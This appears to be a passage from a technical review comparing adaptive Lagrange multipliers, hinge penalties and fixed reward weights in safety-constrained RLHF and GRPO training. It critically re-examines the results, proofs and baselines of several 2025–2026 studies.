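$$\frac{r - \lambda c}{1 + \lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Multiplying by $1 + \lambda$ gives a KL coefficient of $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$ relative to $r - \lambda c$. With Dai and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.1, this equals 0.1 at a multiplier of 1, 0.15 at 2 and 0.55 at 10. They define the fixed-weight reward without this scaling. If the fixed-weight runs used the standard coefficient of 0.1 at every weight, Safe RLHF would have applied a KL penalty 5.5 times as strong at a weight of 10. The weaker penalty could then explain some of the over-optimisation at high weights.

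At a weight of 1 the KL coefficients match, but the balance between reinforcement learning and supervised learning still differs. Dai and colleagues add a supervised loss on Alpaca's original training data to discourage the model from losing earlier abilities. Without the division by $1 + \nu$, reinforcement learning counts twice as much relative to this loss at a weight of 1, and three times as much at 2. This could affect helpfulness even with identical reward and cost models.

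Dai and colleagues don't state the number of seeds, the selection rule or the round of data for the fixed-weight runs. They also used GPT-4 as the judge for this comparison. In their main evaluation, which used Elo ratings (scores computed from pairwise wins), helpfulness rose after three rounds by 245 points with GPT-4 as the judge and by 364 with human judges. Harmlessness rose by 268 and 238 points, respectively. Both kinds of judge rated the model as improved, but they differed on how much, so a small gap between training methods is uncertain.

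Their best-known result doesn't settle the question either. Harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds of training, but those rounds also used new preference data and, from the second round, new adversarial prompts. No fixed-weight model went through the same three rounds.

The cost model probably explains part of the improvement. Dai and colleagues trained it on safety labels as well as rankings, so that a score of zero would separate safe responses from harmful ones. This gave the multiplier a meaningful threshold. When they used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost instead, harmlessness improved much less.

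### A penalty that switches on and off

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replaced the multiplier with a penalty that has a constant coefficient but applies only when the average cost is above the threshold:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[c] - d\big)$$

This is a hinge penalty. For each batch, training includes the cost gradient at full strength if the measured average cost exceeds $d$, and leaves it out otherwise.

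The hinge coefficient only has to be at least $\lambda^*$, the correct multiplier, whereas an ordinary fixed weight has to equal it. By the earlier tangent argument, each unit of cost above the threshold can add at most $\lambda^*$ to the reward, and the hinge penalty subtracts at least that much. Below the threshold there is no penalty, but no policy there has a higher reward than the best one at the threshold. The constrained optimum is therefore the best choice for any such coefficient.

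In the earlier two-response example, a cost limit of 0.2 required a weight of 2.386. The table compares an ordinary weight with a hinge, assuming exact cost measurements and small training steps.

| Coefficient | Average cost, always on | Average cost, hinge | Share of updates with the hinge on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 48% |
| 20 | almost 0 | 0.20 | 12% |

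At a coefficient of 20, the penalty is on for 12% of updates, so its average weight is about 2.4. The hinge produces the correct average weight by switching a larger one on and off, as a thermostat does with a single-setting heater. Under this report's definition of adaptive weighting, the penalty is a feedback rule, although Pandit and colleagues describe it as fixed. Unlike a multiplier, it keeps no running total, so it is not subject to windup.

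However, the hinge depends on a noisy measurement. Suppose the limit in the example is 0.4, the coefficient is 20 and each batch has four responses, the per-device batch size that Pandit and colleagues used. The penalty applies whenever at least two of the four responses are costly, which can happen by chance even if the true average is well below the limit. With small steps, the average cost settles at about 0.07 instead of 0.4, and raising the coefficient to 30 lowers it to about 0.05. A hinge with small batches can therefore be much stricter than its threshold implies, and the coefficient still affects the result.

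Pandit and colleagues' stated settings leave some doubt about when the switch turned off. They give thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, but their cost model's scores lie between 0 and 1. If those thresholds are taken literally, every batch would exceed them and the method would be an ordinary fixed weight of 20. The intended limit was more likely 0.4 or 0.5, because the work builds on the training code and notation of Dai and colleagues, who add the threshold $d$ to the cost instead of subtracting it.

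### How strong is the guarantee?

Pandit and colleagues prove a limit on how far the best policy under the hinge can exceed the threshold. Call that policy $\hat{\pi}$, its violation $v$, and the best policy that meets the constraint $\pi^*$. Since $\hat{\pi}$ maximises the penalised reward and $\pi^*$ pays no penalty,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[r] - \lambda v \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r], \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{\lambda}$$

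They assume that rewards are at most $R$ in absolute value and conclude that a coefficient of $R/\varepsilon$ keeps the violation within $\varepsilon$. But rewards between $-R$ and $R$ can differ by $2R$, so the required coefficient is $2R/\varepsilon$. In their proof, they assume that $\pi^*$ has a penalised reward of at least zero, which is true for non-negative rewards but not for all rewards between $-R$ and $R$.

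For example, suppose $R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so the original theorem gives a coefficient of 10. One policy meets the constraint and has a reward of −1, while another exceeds the threshold by 0.15 and has a reward of 1. After a penalty of 1.5, the second policy still scores higher, at −0.5, even though its violation exceeds 0.1. A coefficient of 20 would prevent this.

The missing factor of two is easy to fix, but the guarantee is also too weak to be useful at the settings Pandit and colleagues chose. They used a coefficient of 20 and clipped scores at 50. If rewards can range from −50 to 50, the corrected bound allows a violation of 5 and the original allows 2.5. The cost never exceeds 1, so neither bound rules out any violation. Guaranteeing a violation of no more than 0.05 would take a coefficient of 2,000. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a moderate coefficient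 by experiment and did not calculate it from the largest reward. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty and applies only to a perfectly optimised policy.

The method also doesn't guarantee that each response is safe. Like Safe RLHF, it limits an average, as Pandit and colleagues say. A stronger argument for the hinge is that any coefficient above $\lambda^*$ works in the ideal problem, and $\lambda^*$ can be much smaller than $2R/\varepsilon$.

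### Human ratings and the new cost model

Human judges compared the method's answers with those of three other models on 1,172 prompts, including some designed to bypass safety training. Two of those models were produced with SACPO, a preference-optimisation method by Wachi and colleagues, and its variant P-SACPO. A tie counts as half a win, and a win rate of 0.5 means the two models did equally well.

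| Opponent | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 0.544 | 0.595 |
| SACPO | 0.600 | 0.519 |
| P-SACPO | 0.574 | 0.513 |

The first result came from 602 wins, 503 losses and 67 ties, which give 0.542 instead of the printed 0.544. With this many prompts, the sampling margin is about 0.03 either way, so both advantages over Safe RLHF are probably real for these models. The margin doesn't include variation between training runs. The abstract's figure of approximately 60% for both qualities fits the harmlessness result against Safe RLHF but overstates the helpfulness result.

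SACPO is the more relevant baseline for the question of fixed weights because, according to Du and colleagues, it requires the right multiplier in advance. The harmlessness advantage over SACPO is within sampling error. However, SACPO trains on existing preference pairs instead of newly generated responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting rule.

A bigger complication in the comparison with Safe RLHF is that Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 prompts and responses labelled safe or unsafe. To separate the effects of changing the cost model and changing the objective, they trained all four combinations. They tested these on prompts from their own dataset and on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark.

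| Cost model | Objective | Safe, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | hinge | 70.3% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| new classifier | multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| new classifier | hinge | 93.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

In human evaluations, the hinge did better with either cost model, and its advantage was much larger with the new one. WildGuard, an external safety classifier, gave a similar pattern on JailbreakBench. The hinge raised the share of safe responses from 53.0% to 63.5% under the old cost model and from 68.0% to 93.5% under the new one. These comparisons are the study's best evidence that the objective mattered, because each keeps the cost model the same.

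It is still unclear which part of the objective mattered. Safe RLHF divides its loss by $1 + \lambda$, so the cost term's weight never exceeds 1. Pandit and colleagues removed that division, so the cost term has a weight of 20 whenever the hinge is active. A multiplier's settings also need to suit its cost model, and the new scores run from 0 to 1 instead of far on both sides of zero. A multiplier could lose to a hinge just because its settings didn't suit the scores.

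Even the old cost model may not have worked as intended. Pandit and colleagues tested it on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's test data and found that it labelled 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe. Its overall accuracy was 57.8%, whereas Dai and colleagues reported between 84.54% and 95.62% for their cost models. Pandit and colleagues blame the way the model learned from rankings, but a different version of the model or a different cut-off between safe and unsafe could also explain the gap. If the same problem affected training, the multiplier would have kept responding to nonexistent violations.

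The test of different coefficients is hard to interpret. With values between 3 and 10, nearly half of the previously unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts met the safety cut-off, but many others still failed it. At 30, every response met it, but many became less helpful. Pandit and colleagues chose 20 as a compromise. They call the 3–10 setting "dynamic" in one place and "tuned" in another, and attribute its remaining unsafe responses to the instability of changing multipliers. But the penalty in that setting was also at most a third as strong as at 30, which could explain the result equally well. To separate the two explanations, they would have had to compare a changing coefficient with a constant one of similar average size.

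The loss of helpfulness at 30 also shows that the hinge still needed tuning. In the ideal problem, every coefficient above $\lambda^*$ leads to the same policy. Noise in small batches and large update steps may explain why that didn't happen here. The four-way comparison has no arm with a tuned weight that stays on throughout training, so it shows an advantage over one multiplier method but doesn't test ordinary fixed weights.

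### More recent constrained methods

Later work has often changed the constraint or the training procedure, so it is less informative about the weights. Chittepu and colleagues describe several such methods. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence safety guarantee instead of a limit on average cost. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO reverses a preference pair when annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, then trains on the corrected data.

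*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the Safe RLHF objective with a cap on the multiplier. The experiment tracks the combined objective on a separate set of responses to see whether training converges. This tests the optimiser, but a run could converge well without giving a better trade-off than a fixed weight.

Du and colleagues come closer to a useful comparison. They first train a model on helpfulness preferences, then use it in place of a reward model while training a second model on harmlessness preferences. This requires two trained models instead of Safe RLHF's three. They report that their method beats SACPO and performs about as well as P-SACPO. Both SACPO and P-SACPO need the right multiplier in advance, so matching P-SACPO without it would be a practical advantage.

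The missing control would take little extra training, because the 20 adaptive steps described earlier start from a model trained with a fixed multiplier of 2. The researchers could train a second copy of that model for the same 20 steps with the multiplier still at 2. Any difference beyond the variation between seeds would come from the dual update. They could then repeat the 20 steps with the multiplier frozen at the final value from the adaptive run, to test whether changing the multiplier during training mattered or only its final value.

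## Do multipliers beat fixed weights when training on verifiable rewards and length?

In five studies from 2025 and 2026, Lagrange multipliers usually did better than the fixed weights chosen for comparison. Some of the gain came from standardising each reward separately, which also works with fixed weights. The rest is hard to interpret because the fixed weights had little tuning or because the models ended with different trade-offs between accuracy and length.

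### How group normalisation changes the weights

A program computes verifiable rewards by checking each response. Training on these rewards usually uses GRPO or a similar algorithm, so the reward weights interact with group normalisation in a way that Girgis and colleagues worked out.

Let $x_{ij}$ be the score of response $i$ on component $j$, with costs entered as negative scores. The weighted sum is $S_i = \sum_j \lambda_j x_{ij}$. Let $\sigma_j$ be the standard deviation of component $j$ within the group, and $Z_{ij}$ the standardised score. Subtracting the group mean from $S_i$ leaves $\sum_j \lambda_j \sigma_j Z_{ij}$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the sum, $\sigma_S$, then gives

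$$A_i = \sum_j \frac{\lambda_j\, \sigma_j}{\sigma_S}\, Z_{ij}$$

The fraction is the effective weight of component $j$. Since $\sigma_S$ depends on every multiplier, changing one changes the effective weight of every component.

In a hypothetical example, one prompt has four responses, two correct and two wrong. In each pair, one response has 600 tokens and the other 400. The long correct response and the short wrong one also contain a format error. Correctness and format errors are scored as 0 or 1, and length is measured in thousands of tokens. The three scores are uncorrelated across the four responses.

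| Component | Standard deviation | Effective weight, all multipliers 1 | Effective weight, format multiplier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Length | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Format | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Tripling the format multiplier raises the effective weight of format by only 35% and cuts the effective weights of correctness and length by 55% each. The ratio between correctness and length stays at 5 to 1 because, within one group, the shared denominator cancels out. Girgis and colleagues say that changing one multiplier also alters the relative weighting of the other components, but this happens only when training averages over many prompts, because each prompt has its own denominator.

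The distortion is worse when a component stops varying. If all four responses are correct and well formatted, only length differs between them, so the effective weight of length is exactly 1, whether its multiplier is 1 or 0.001. A multiplier near zero should nearly switch off the length penalty, but on this prompt it pushes towards shorter answers as strongly as a multiplier of 1.

Correlated scores cause a different problem. Suppose the correct answers are exactly the ones that break a rule. With a weight of 1 on correctness and $\lambda$ on the violation, each correct answer scores $1 - \lambda$ and each wrong one scores 0. At $\lambda = 0.9$ the scores are nearly equal, but normalisation removes the size of the gap, so the update pushes the model towards breaking the rule as strongly as it would at $\lambda = 0$. At $\lambda = 1.1$ the push is equally strong in the other direction. A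 multiplier that hovers near the right value would therefore make the model swing back and forth, whereas smaller updates would let it settle.

Girgis and colleagues saw this kind of distortion in a small simulation, where an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid to reach a goal and should avoid lava tiles. When they summed the rewards with fixed weights, a lava weight of just 0.01 reduced lava visits almost to the minimum. When they used multipliers with a 1% limit on visits, the agent avoided lava almost completely from early in training, even though the multipliers stayed small. It was safer than the limit required and reached the goal less often as a result.

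### Standardising each reward separately

Separately normalised advantages avoid these effects:

$$A_i = \sum_j \lambda_j\, Z_{ij}$$

In the group where only length varies, a multiplier of 0.001 now gives a push of 0.001. In the example where correct answers break the rule, the push passes smoothly through zero as $\lambda$ crosses 1. In the grid, lava visits fell gradually as Girgis and colleagues raised the fixed weight. With multipliers, the agent used most of its 1% allowance for lava visits.

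Separate normalisation does not require multipliers. MO-GRPO (2025) and GDPO (2026) apply constant weights to separately normalised advantages. A study that introduces both multipliers and separate normalisation therefore has to show which of them helped.

Separate normalisation also changes what a weight means, because it enlarges differences in reward components that vary little. In the four-response example with all weights at 1, a 200-token difference in length counts as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer, whereas it would count a fifth as much without separate normalisation.

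The effect of a constant weight on a standardised score changes as the model learns. Suppose 16 responses undergo a pass/fail check. If eight fail, each failure scores 2 standard deviations below a pass. If only one fails, it scores 4.1 below. The same weight therefore penalises each failure more heavily as failures become rarer. This is why MO-GRPO can count as adaptive even though its weights are constant. It also means that the duality argument, which concerns constant weights on raw scores, doesn't carry over directly. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their update doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective. In principle, a multiplier can compensate for the shift because it keeps adjusting to the measured failure rate.

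### Driving with two fixed weightings

In the driving experiment described earlier, Girgis and colleagues tested both normalisation orders with fixed weights and with multipliers. A planned route scores zero on the NAVSIM benchmark if it breaks a basic rule, such as staying in the drivable area. Otherwise, its score is an average of progress, comfort and similar measures. Stage 1 uses 450 real scenes, and stage 2 uses 5,462 synthetic ones in which the car starts from a poor position.

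One fixed weighting gave each of four components a weight of 0.25. The other, based on how the model drove before reinforcement learning, gave 0.8 to staying on the drivable area, 0.1 to avoiding collisions, and 0.05 each to driving in the right direction and to the average of the other measures.

| Weights | Stage 1, summed | Stage 1, separate | Stage 2, summed | Stage 2, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
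| Fixed, equal | 0.445 | 0.490 | 0.347 | 0.370 |
| Fixed, informed | 0.463 | 0.623 | 0.350 | 0.385 |
| Multipliers | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.436 | 0.516 |

With separate normalisation, multipliers scored 0.151 higher on stage 1 than the better fixed weighting. Separate normalisation itself added 0.031 on stage 1 and 0.080 on stage 2 when multipliers were used. With only 450 scenes, sampling error could explain much of the stage 1 gain from normalisation, but the stage 2 gain is more reliable. Girgis and colleagues also trained with multipliers using PPO, which needs no group normalisation. PPO scored 0.737 on stage 1 and 0.536 on stage 2, the higher stage 2 score of the two algorithms. In this experiment, multipliers contributed more than the order of normalisation.

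The fixed weights were a weak baseline, though. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.651 on stage 1 and 0.444 on stage 2, so all four fixed-weight runs made it worse. In the best of them, compliance with the drivable area had 80% of the weight but still fell from 78.9% to 76.5%, while the progress score rose from 0.836 to 0.890.

One possible reason is that a pass/fail check gives no signal when all 16 responses to a scene pass or all fail, whereas progress varies in almost every group. A weight of 0.05 on the average that includes progress could then have far more influence than its size suggests. The multipliers could push that weight much lower, and neither fixed weighting set it that low. Girgis and colleagues could have built a stronger baseline by fixing the weights at their averages from the adaptive run. Each run took nearly 20 hours on eight GPUs, so a large search would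 have been expensive, but this baseline needed only one more run.

### Maths problems at different lengths

Girgis and colleagues also trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The main reward was for short answers. The constraints required 99% of responses to follow the format and 99% to give an integer. They also required at least 75% of answers to be correct for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 90% for the 3-billion one and 95% for the 7-billion one. The fixed-weight baseline was GDPO.

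| Model size | GDPO, fixed weights | Multipliers, summed | Multipliers, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 62.9% at 297 tokens | 64.0% at 247 tokens | 71.2% at 293 tokens |
| 3B | 77.0% at 330 tokens | 75.1% at 335 tokens | 80.2% at 350 tokens |
| 7B | 76.8% at 127 tokens | 73.1% at 120 tokens | 88.7% at 257 tokens |

The 7B model has the largest gap in correctness, 11.9 points, but the multiplier run also used twice as many tokens as GDPO. GDPO's weights led to very short answers, while the 95% threshold made the multipliers favour correctness. A larger fixed weight on correctness would probably also have produced longer and more accurate answers, and the results don't show how accurate GDPO would have been at 257 tokens.

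The 1.5B comparison is better evidence. Both models average just under 300 tokens, and the multiplier run is 8.3 points more accurate. Format compliance is the same, though GDPO gives valid integers slightly more often. At 3B, the multiplier run is 3.2 points more accurate and 6% longer. Both methods normalise the reward components separately, so adaptation could be the cause. But Girgis and colleagues don't report GDPO's weights and didn't sweep fixed weights on this task, so poorly chosen weights could explain the gap equally well.

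We can see the effect of normalisation by comparing the two multiplier columns. Separate normalisation gained 5.1 points at 3B, where the lengths are close. At 7B it gained 15.6 points, but the answers were again twice as long.

Girgis and colleagues report that all the correctness thresholds held on the training problems. On the test problems, the separately normalised runs fell 4 to 10 points below their thresholds, and the summed 7B run fell 22 points below. A developer who picks a threshold because it has a clear meaning can't assume the trained model will meet it on new prompts.

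### The same rewards with constant and changing weights

*Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) tests adaptation more directly by comparing constant weights with multipliers under the same rewards and normalisation. Its 7-billion-parameter model writes out its reasoning before answering questions about the position of objects in images. When training rewarded only correct, well-formatted answers, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1% over 1,000 steps, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%.

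They therefore added three constraints. Another language model, acting as judge, had to find that the answer followed from the reasoning 95% of the time. A second judge, which could see the image, had to find 95% of the descriptive sentences accurate. The boxes the model drew around objects had to reach an average overlap score of 0.7. The two judged constraints count only correct answers, because otherwise the model could satisfy them with wrong answers backed by consistent, accurate reasoning.

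| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning contradicts answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 65.17% | 26.12% |
| Consistency and box rewards added, summed | 64.97% | 4.22% |
| All three rewards, separate, constant weights of 1 | 66.32% | 1.11% |
| All three rewards, separate, multipliers | 67.16% | 1.73% |

Adding two rewards to the ordinary sum removed most of the contradictions. The run with separate normalisation and constant weights was 1.35 points more accurate and had even fewer contradictions. That run also included the reward for accurate descriptions and used different weights, so normalisation may not explain all of the improvement.

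Replacing constant weights with multipliers raised accuracy by 0.84 points, but it also raised contradictions by 0.62 points. Kancheti and colleagues call the separate normalisation the main source of the improvement. The two models balanced accuracy against contradictions slightly differently, and a constant a little below 1 might have matched the adaptive run. They tested only one constant, the multipliers' starting value.

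The difference in average accuracy is small, since a gain of 5.9 points on one of the seven benchmarks would be enough to produce it. Results can vary that much between benchmarks, and more than half of the full method's gain over task-only training came from MindCube, where accuracy rose from 41.71% to 49.28%.

Given the thresholds and step size, a consistency rate of 98% would lower the consistency multiplier by 0.0015 per update, taking it from 1 to zero in about 670 updates. The trained model's descriptions were accurate 86% of the time in testing. If training scores were similar, the multiplier on descriptions would have risen from 1 to its ceiling of 5 in about 890 updates. The run may therefore have ended with little weight on consistency and a lot on accurate description. Training with fixed weights in that pattern would show whether the model needed the weights to change gradually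 or only needed different constants.

### A multiplier on reasoning length

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, trained two reasoning models on maths problems with a target average length $L_t$. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, without a KL penalty. The reward for each response was

$$\tilde{r} = \text{clip}\left(r - \lambda \max\left(0, \frac{L}{L_t} - 1\right),\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $L$ is the length. Only tokens beyond the target cost anything, so the model gains nothing by giving extremely short answers. Because of the clip, wrong answers can't lose any reward for length, since they already score −1. The penalty therefore applies only to correct answers that run over the target.

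The multiplier follows the plain dual update. The baseline, LEASH-C, keeps $\lambda$ fixed at the adaptive run's starting value. Both versions sum the rewards before normalising them, so any difference between them can't be due to normalisation. The table gives accuracy and average length on four sets of competition problems.

| Model and target | Before training | Constant penalty | Multiplier |
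|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | 33.1% at 15,727 | 31.5% at 6,635 | 33.9% at 5,873 |
| 4B, 12,000 tokens | 75.5% at 19,553 | 73.5% at 15,953 | 74.6% at 14,428 |
| 4B, 8,000 tokens | 75.5% at 19,553 | 69.9% at 12,072 | 70.1% at 12,042 |

In the top two rows, the multiplier run gives shorter and more accurate responses than the constant-weight run, so a different tradeoff between length and accuracy can't explain the result. In the bottom row, the two runs have almost the same length and accuracy. All the models exceed their length targets here because the limit applied to the training problems, which were easier.

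On two general benchmarks outside mathematics, the multiplier run was 1.8 points more accurate than the constant-penalty run at the 8,000-token target and 0.8 points less accurate at the 12,000-token target, with responses of similar length. Li, Ma and colleagues write that the multiplier run at the 12,000-token target gained 1.3 points over the original model, but their table shows that gain for the constant penalty and a gain of 0.5 points for the multiplier.

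Li, Ma and colleagues do not report tuning the fixed weights, which were 0.1 for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger. The adaptive run for the smaller model probably used a much stronger penalty for most of its early training. Its average length began near 9,000 tokens, and the multiplier peaked around step 150. If the violation shrank steadily over those steps, the multiplier would have reached about 0.57, nearly six times the fixed weight. It then fell to almost zero by step 450. A fixed weight of about 0.3 would have matched the average multiplier over those 450 steps and made the comparison fairer.

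The end of the run also fits the distortion caused by group normalisation. With the multiplier near zero, the average length on the training problems settled near 2,000 tokens instead of returning to the 4,000-token target. Suppose four answers to a prompt are all correct and one of them has 6,000 tokens. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the long answer scores 0.95 and the others 1. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the long answer scores 0.9995. After normalisation, its advantage is −1.73 in both cases, so training could have kept penalising such answers at full strength as long as the multiplier stayed above zero. The model may also have found shorter reasoning that worked just as well. A run with separately normalised advantages would help distinguish these explanations.

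Li, Ma and colleagues also tested models released by other researchers. LASER-DE was more accurate than the 1.5B multiplier run (34.6%) but used 7,366 tokens. ThinkPrune was less accurate (31.4%) and used 5,369. These models had different training data as well as different length rules, so comparing them with the multiplier run reveals little about the effect of changing weights.

### A comparison at matched length

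*When Rewards Disagree* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes one of the few comparisons that deliberately match output length. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos, with rewards for format, task accuracy and brevity. Their rule, GRAB, chooses new weights for every group of responses, and they tested it against fixed weights and a Lagrange multiplier on length.

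GRAB first measures how the components correlate within the group. It then finds the non-negative weights $\alpha$, adding to 1, that minimise

$$\alpha^{\top} C\, \alpha$$

where $C$ is the matrix of correlations. If two components rise and fall together, they share weight, and a component that conflicts with the others gets more. GRAB applies these weights to the raw scores after subtracting their means, then standardises the total.

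All the runs below started from the same checkpoint and used groups of 16 responses. The accuracy column averages the nine accuracy measures that Li, Guo and colleagues report, and the length column averages length across four benchmarks. Each figure they report is a mean over three seeds.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 51.2 | 3,150 |
| GDPO, equal fixed weights | 52.1 | 2,940 |
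| Fixed weights, task counted double | 54.2 | 3,141 |
| Multiplier on length | 52.5 | 2,516 |
| GRAB | 54.4 | 2,521 |

Normalising each reward separately, which is how GDPO differs from GRPO, gained 0.9 points and shortened the answers by 7%. Doubling the task weight gained 3.0 points and barely changed their length. Comparing a new method only with equal weights would therefore have overstated its advantage by about three points.

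The multiplier run kept the doubled task weight and changed only the weight on length. Its answers were 20% shorter than the fixed-weight run's, and its accuracy was 1.7 points lower. This doesn't show which approach is better, because Li, Guo and colleagues chose the fixed weights for accuracy and the multiplier's target to match GRAB's length. They also swept the fixed weights and found that the choice considerably affected both accuracy and length. The multiplier should be compared with fixed weights from such a sweep that produce answers of about 2,500 tokens.

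In the matched comparison, GRAB was ahead of the multiplier on all nine measures. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute this to the multiplier's use of the same trade-off between accuracy and length for every group. They argue that responses can be shortened without harm only in groups whose responses already agree.

GRAB's formula doesn't fully support that explanation. When only two components vary, the minimum always lies at equal weights, whatever their correlation. After the supervised stages of training, many groups probably contain only well-formatted responses, so only task accuracy and length vary. In those groups, GRAB gives almost the same advantages as GRPO with equal weights. Its gain over GRPO would have to come mainly from groups where format varies too, which makes a 20% cut in length surprising. Counting how often GRAB's weights were unequal would help to explain the cut.

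### A multiplier that changes which prompts count

The multipliers so far have balanced goals that can conflict, but Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, used one to reduce a type of error. They trained models to answer questions about images with fewer "elusive hallucinations", which are false statements that people fail to notice. Five volunteers judged each item under a time limit, and a question's risk weight $w$ is the share who got it wrong. The constraint limits the average risk over all the model's answers, where a wrong answer counts as $w$ and a correct one as zero.

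Their method, DAPO-V, gives each response the advantage

$$A = \left(1 + \frac{\lambda w}{p}\right)(C - \bar{C})$$

Here $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{C}$ is its average over the group, and $p$ is the share of training questions with human ratings. A correct answer both raises the reward and helps satisfy the constraint, so the multiplier only changes how much each prompt counts.

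The bracket with $\lambda$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so ordinary group normalisation would cancel it. Pang and colleagues therefore subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. When they tested this change without the penalty, accuracy on elusive questions was 0.9 to 2.2 points lower than with ordinary DAPO, so the change in normalisation doesn't explain the gains.

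They compared the multiplier with several fixed coefficients and put two of them in a table. Each cell below gives accuracy on elusive questions, then accuracy on all questions.

| Model | DAPO, no penalty | Fixed 0.5 | Fixed 1 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 44.5 / 70.0 | 47.1 / 72.3 | 50.7 / 73.6 | 54.2 / 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.9 / 77.8 | 60.7 / 78.8 | 59.6 / 77.5 | 64.7 / 78.3 |
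| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 56.8 / 77.3 | 57.0 / 77.4 | 63.8 / 78.5 | 65.1 / 79.0 |

On elusive questions, the multiplier beat the better of these two coefficients on all three models, by 3.5, 4.1 and 1.3 points. That consistency is more persuasive than any single gap, because the dataset has only 715 elusive questions and most were presumably used for training. If a fifth are in the test set, a gap of 1.3 points is about two questions. On both Qwen models, a fixed coefficient had higher overall accuracy, and Pang and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off.

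The multiplier may also have risen above the range of the fixed coefficients. The budget that worked best on validation data was an average risk of 0.1, but the trained models still had risks between 0.11 and 0.15 on the test set. If the risk in training also stayed above the budget, the multiplier would have kept rising and could have passed 1. In that case, larger fixed coefficients, or a preset schedule that rises at the same rate, might have done as well. Raising the multiplier helps only up to a point, however. With a budget of zero, which makes the multiplier rise as long as any weighted error remains, accuracy on elusive questions fell by 3.1 to 5.1 points.

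The multiplier's results also depended on how Pang and colleagues measured risk. DAPO discards prompts on which every response is right or every response is wrong, since they provide no training signal. DAPO-V measures risk before this filtering. Measuring it only on the remaining prompts lowered accuracy on elusive questions by 2.0, 8.8 and 5.7 points. On the two larger models, that loss was bigger than the multiplier's lead over the better fixed coefficient. A fixed coefficient avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any measurement during training.

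## Do other rules for changing weights beat fixed ones?

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested rules that change the weights without aiming to satisfy a constraint. These rules usually beat the fixed weights in the same study, but most of those fixed weights were equal or lightly tuned. In two of the studies, constant weights gave much of the same gain when each reward was normalised separately. None of the main comparisons included a preset schedule of weights.

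### What a changing weight can gain

Models learn some rewards faster than others. A model may learn the required answer format within 50 steps but keep improving at the task for hundreds more. Once the format is nearly perfect, any weight on it may be wasted.

A simple model shows how much changing the weights during a run could help. Suppose the run lasts 100 steps, and each step provides one unit of learning effort, which the weights divide between format and correctness. Format takes 20 units to learn. The error rate starts at 80% and halves with every 40 units that go into correctness.

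In the last column of the table, there is the added complication that the checker can't read badly formatted answers. Effort on correctness then counts only for the share of answers in the right format, and that share rises steadily with effort on format.

| Weights | Final accuracy, rewards independent | Final accuracy, format needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Equal throughout | 66% | 60% |
| Best constant weights | 80% | 64% |
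| Equal until format is perfect, then all on correctness | 80% | 76% |
| All on format for 20 steps, then all on correctness | 80% | 80% |

Equal weights waste half of each of the last 60 steps. If the rewards are independent, a constant weight of 0.2 on format avoids this, and no changing weight can do better. Weights that change during training beat every constant weight only when the order of learning matters, as in the last column. Even then, the developer could set the weights for both stages in advance, as in the bottom row.

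Ordinary group normalisation can also recover the wasted effort, because it gives correctness an effective weight of 1 once every response in a group has the right format. Equal weights would then do about as well as the adaptive rule in the third row. Separate normalisation has a similar effect if a final step standardises the summed advantages across the batch, as in GDPO.

The recovery is only partial while format still varies somewhat, because separate normalisation enlarges the few remaining differences. Those differences are real errors that training should correct if they come from a pass/fail check, but they may be mostly noise if they come from another language model's graded score.

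### Moving weight towards unfinished rewards

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, try to reduce this noise by giving each reward a weight in proportion to its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean:

$$w_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_l \text{CV}_l}, \qquad \text{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}$$

SAW recalculates the weights for each batch from that batch alone. For a pass/fail reward, the coefficient is 4.4 when 5% of responses pass, 1 when half pass and 0.23 when 95% pass. The rule therefore gives more weight to rewards the model rarely earns.

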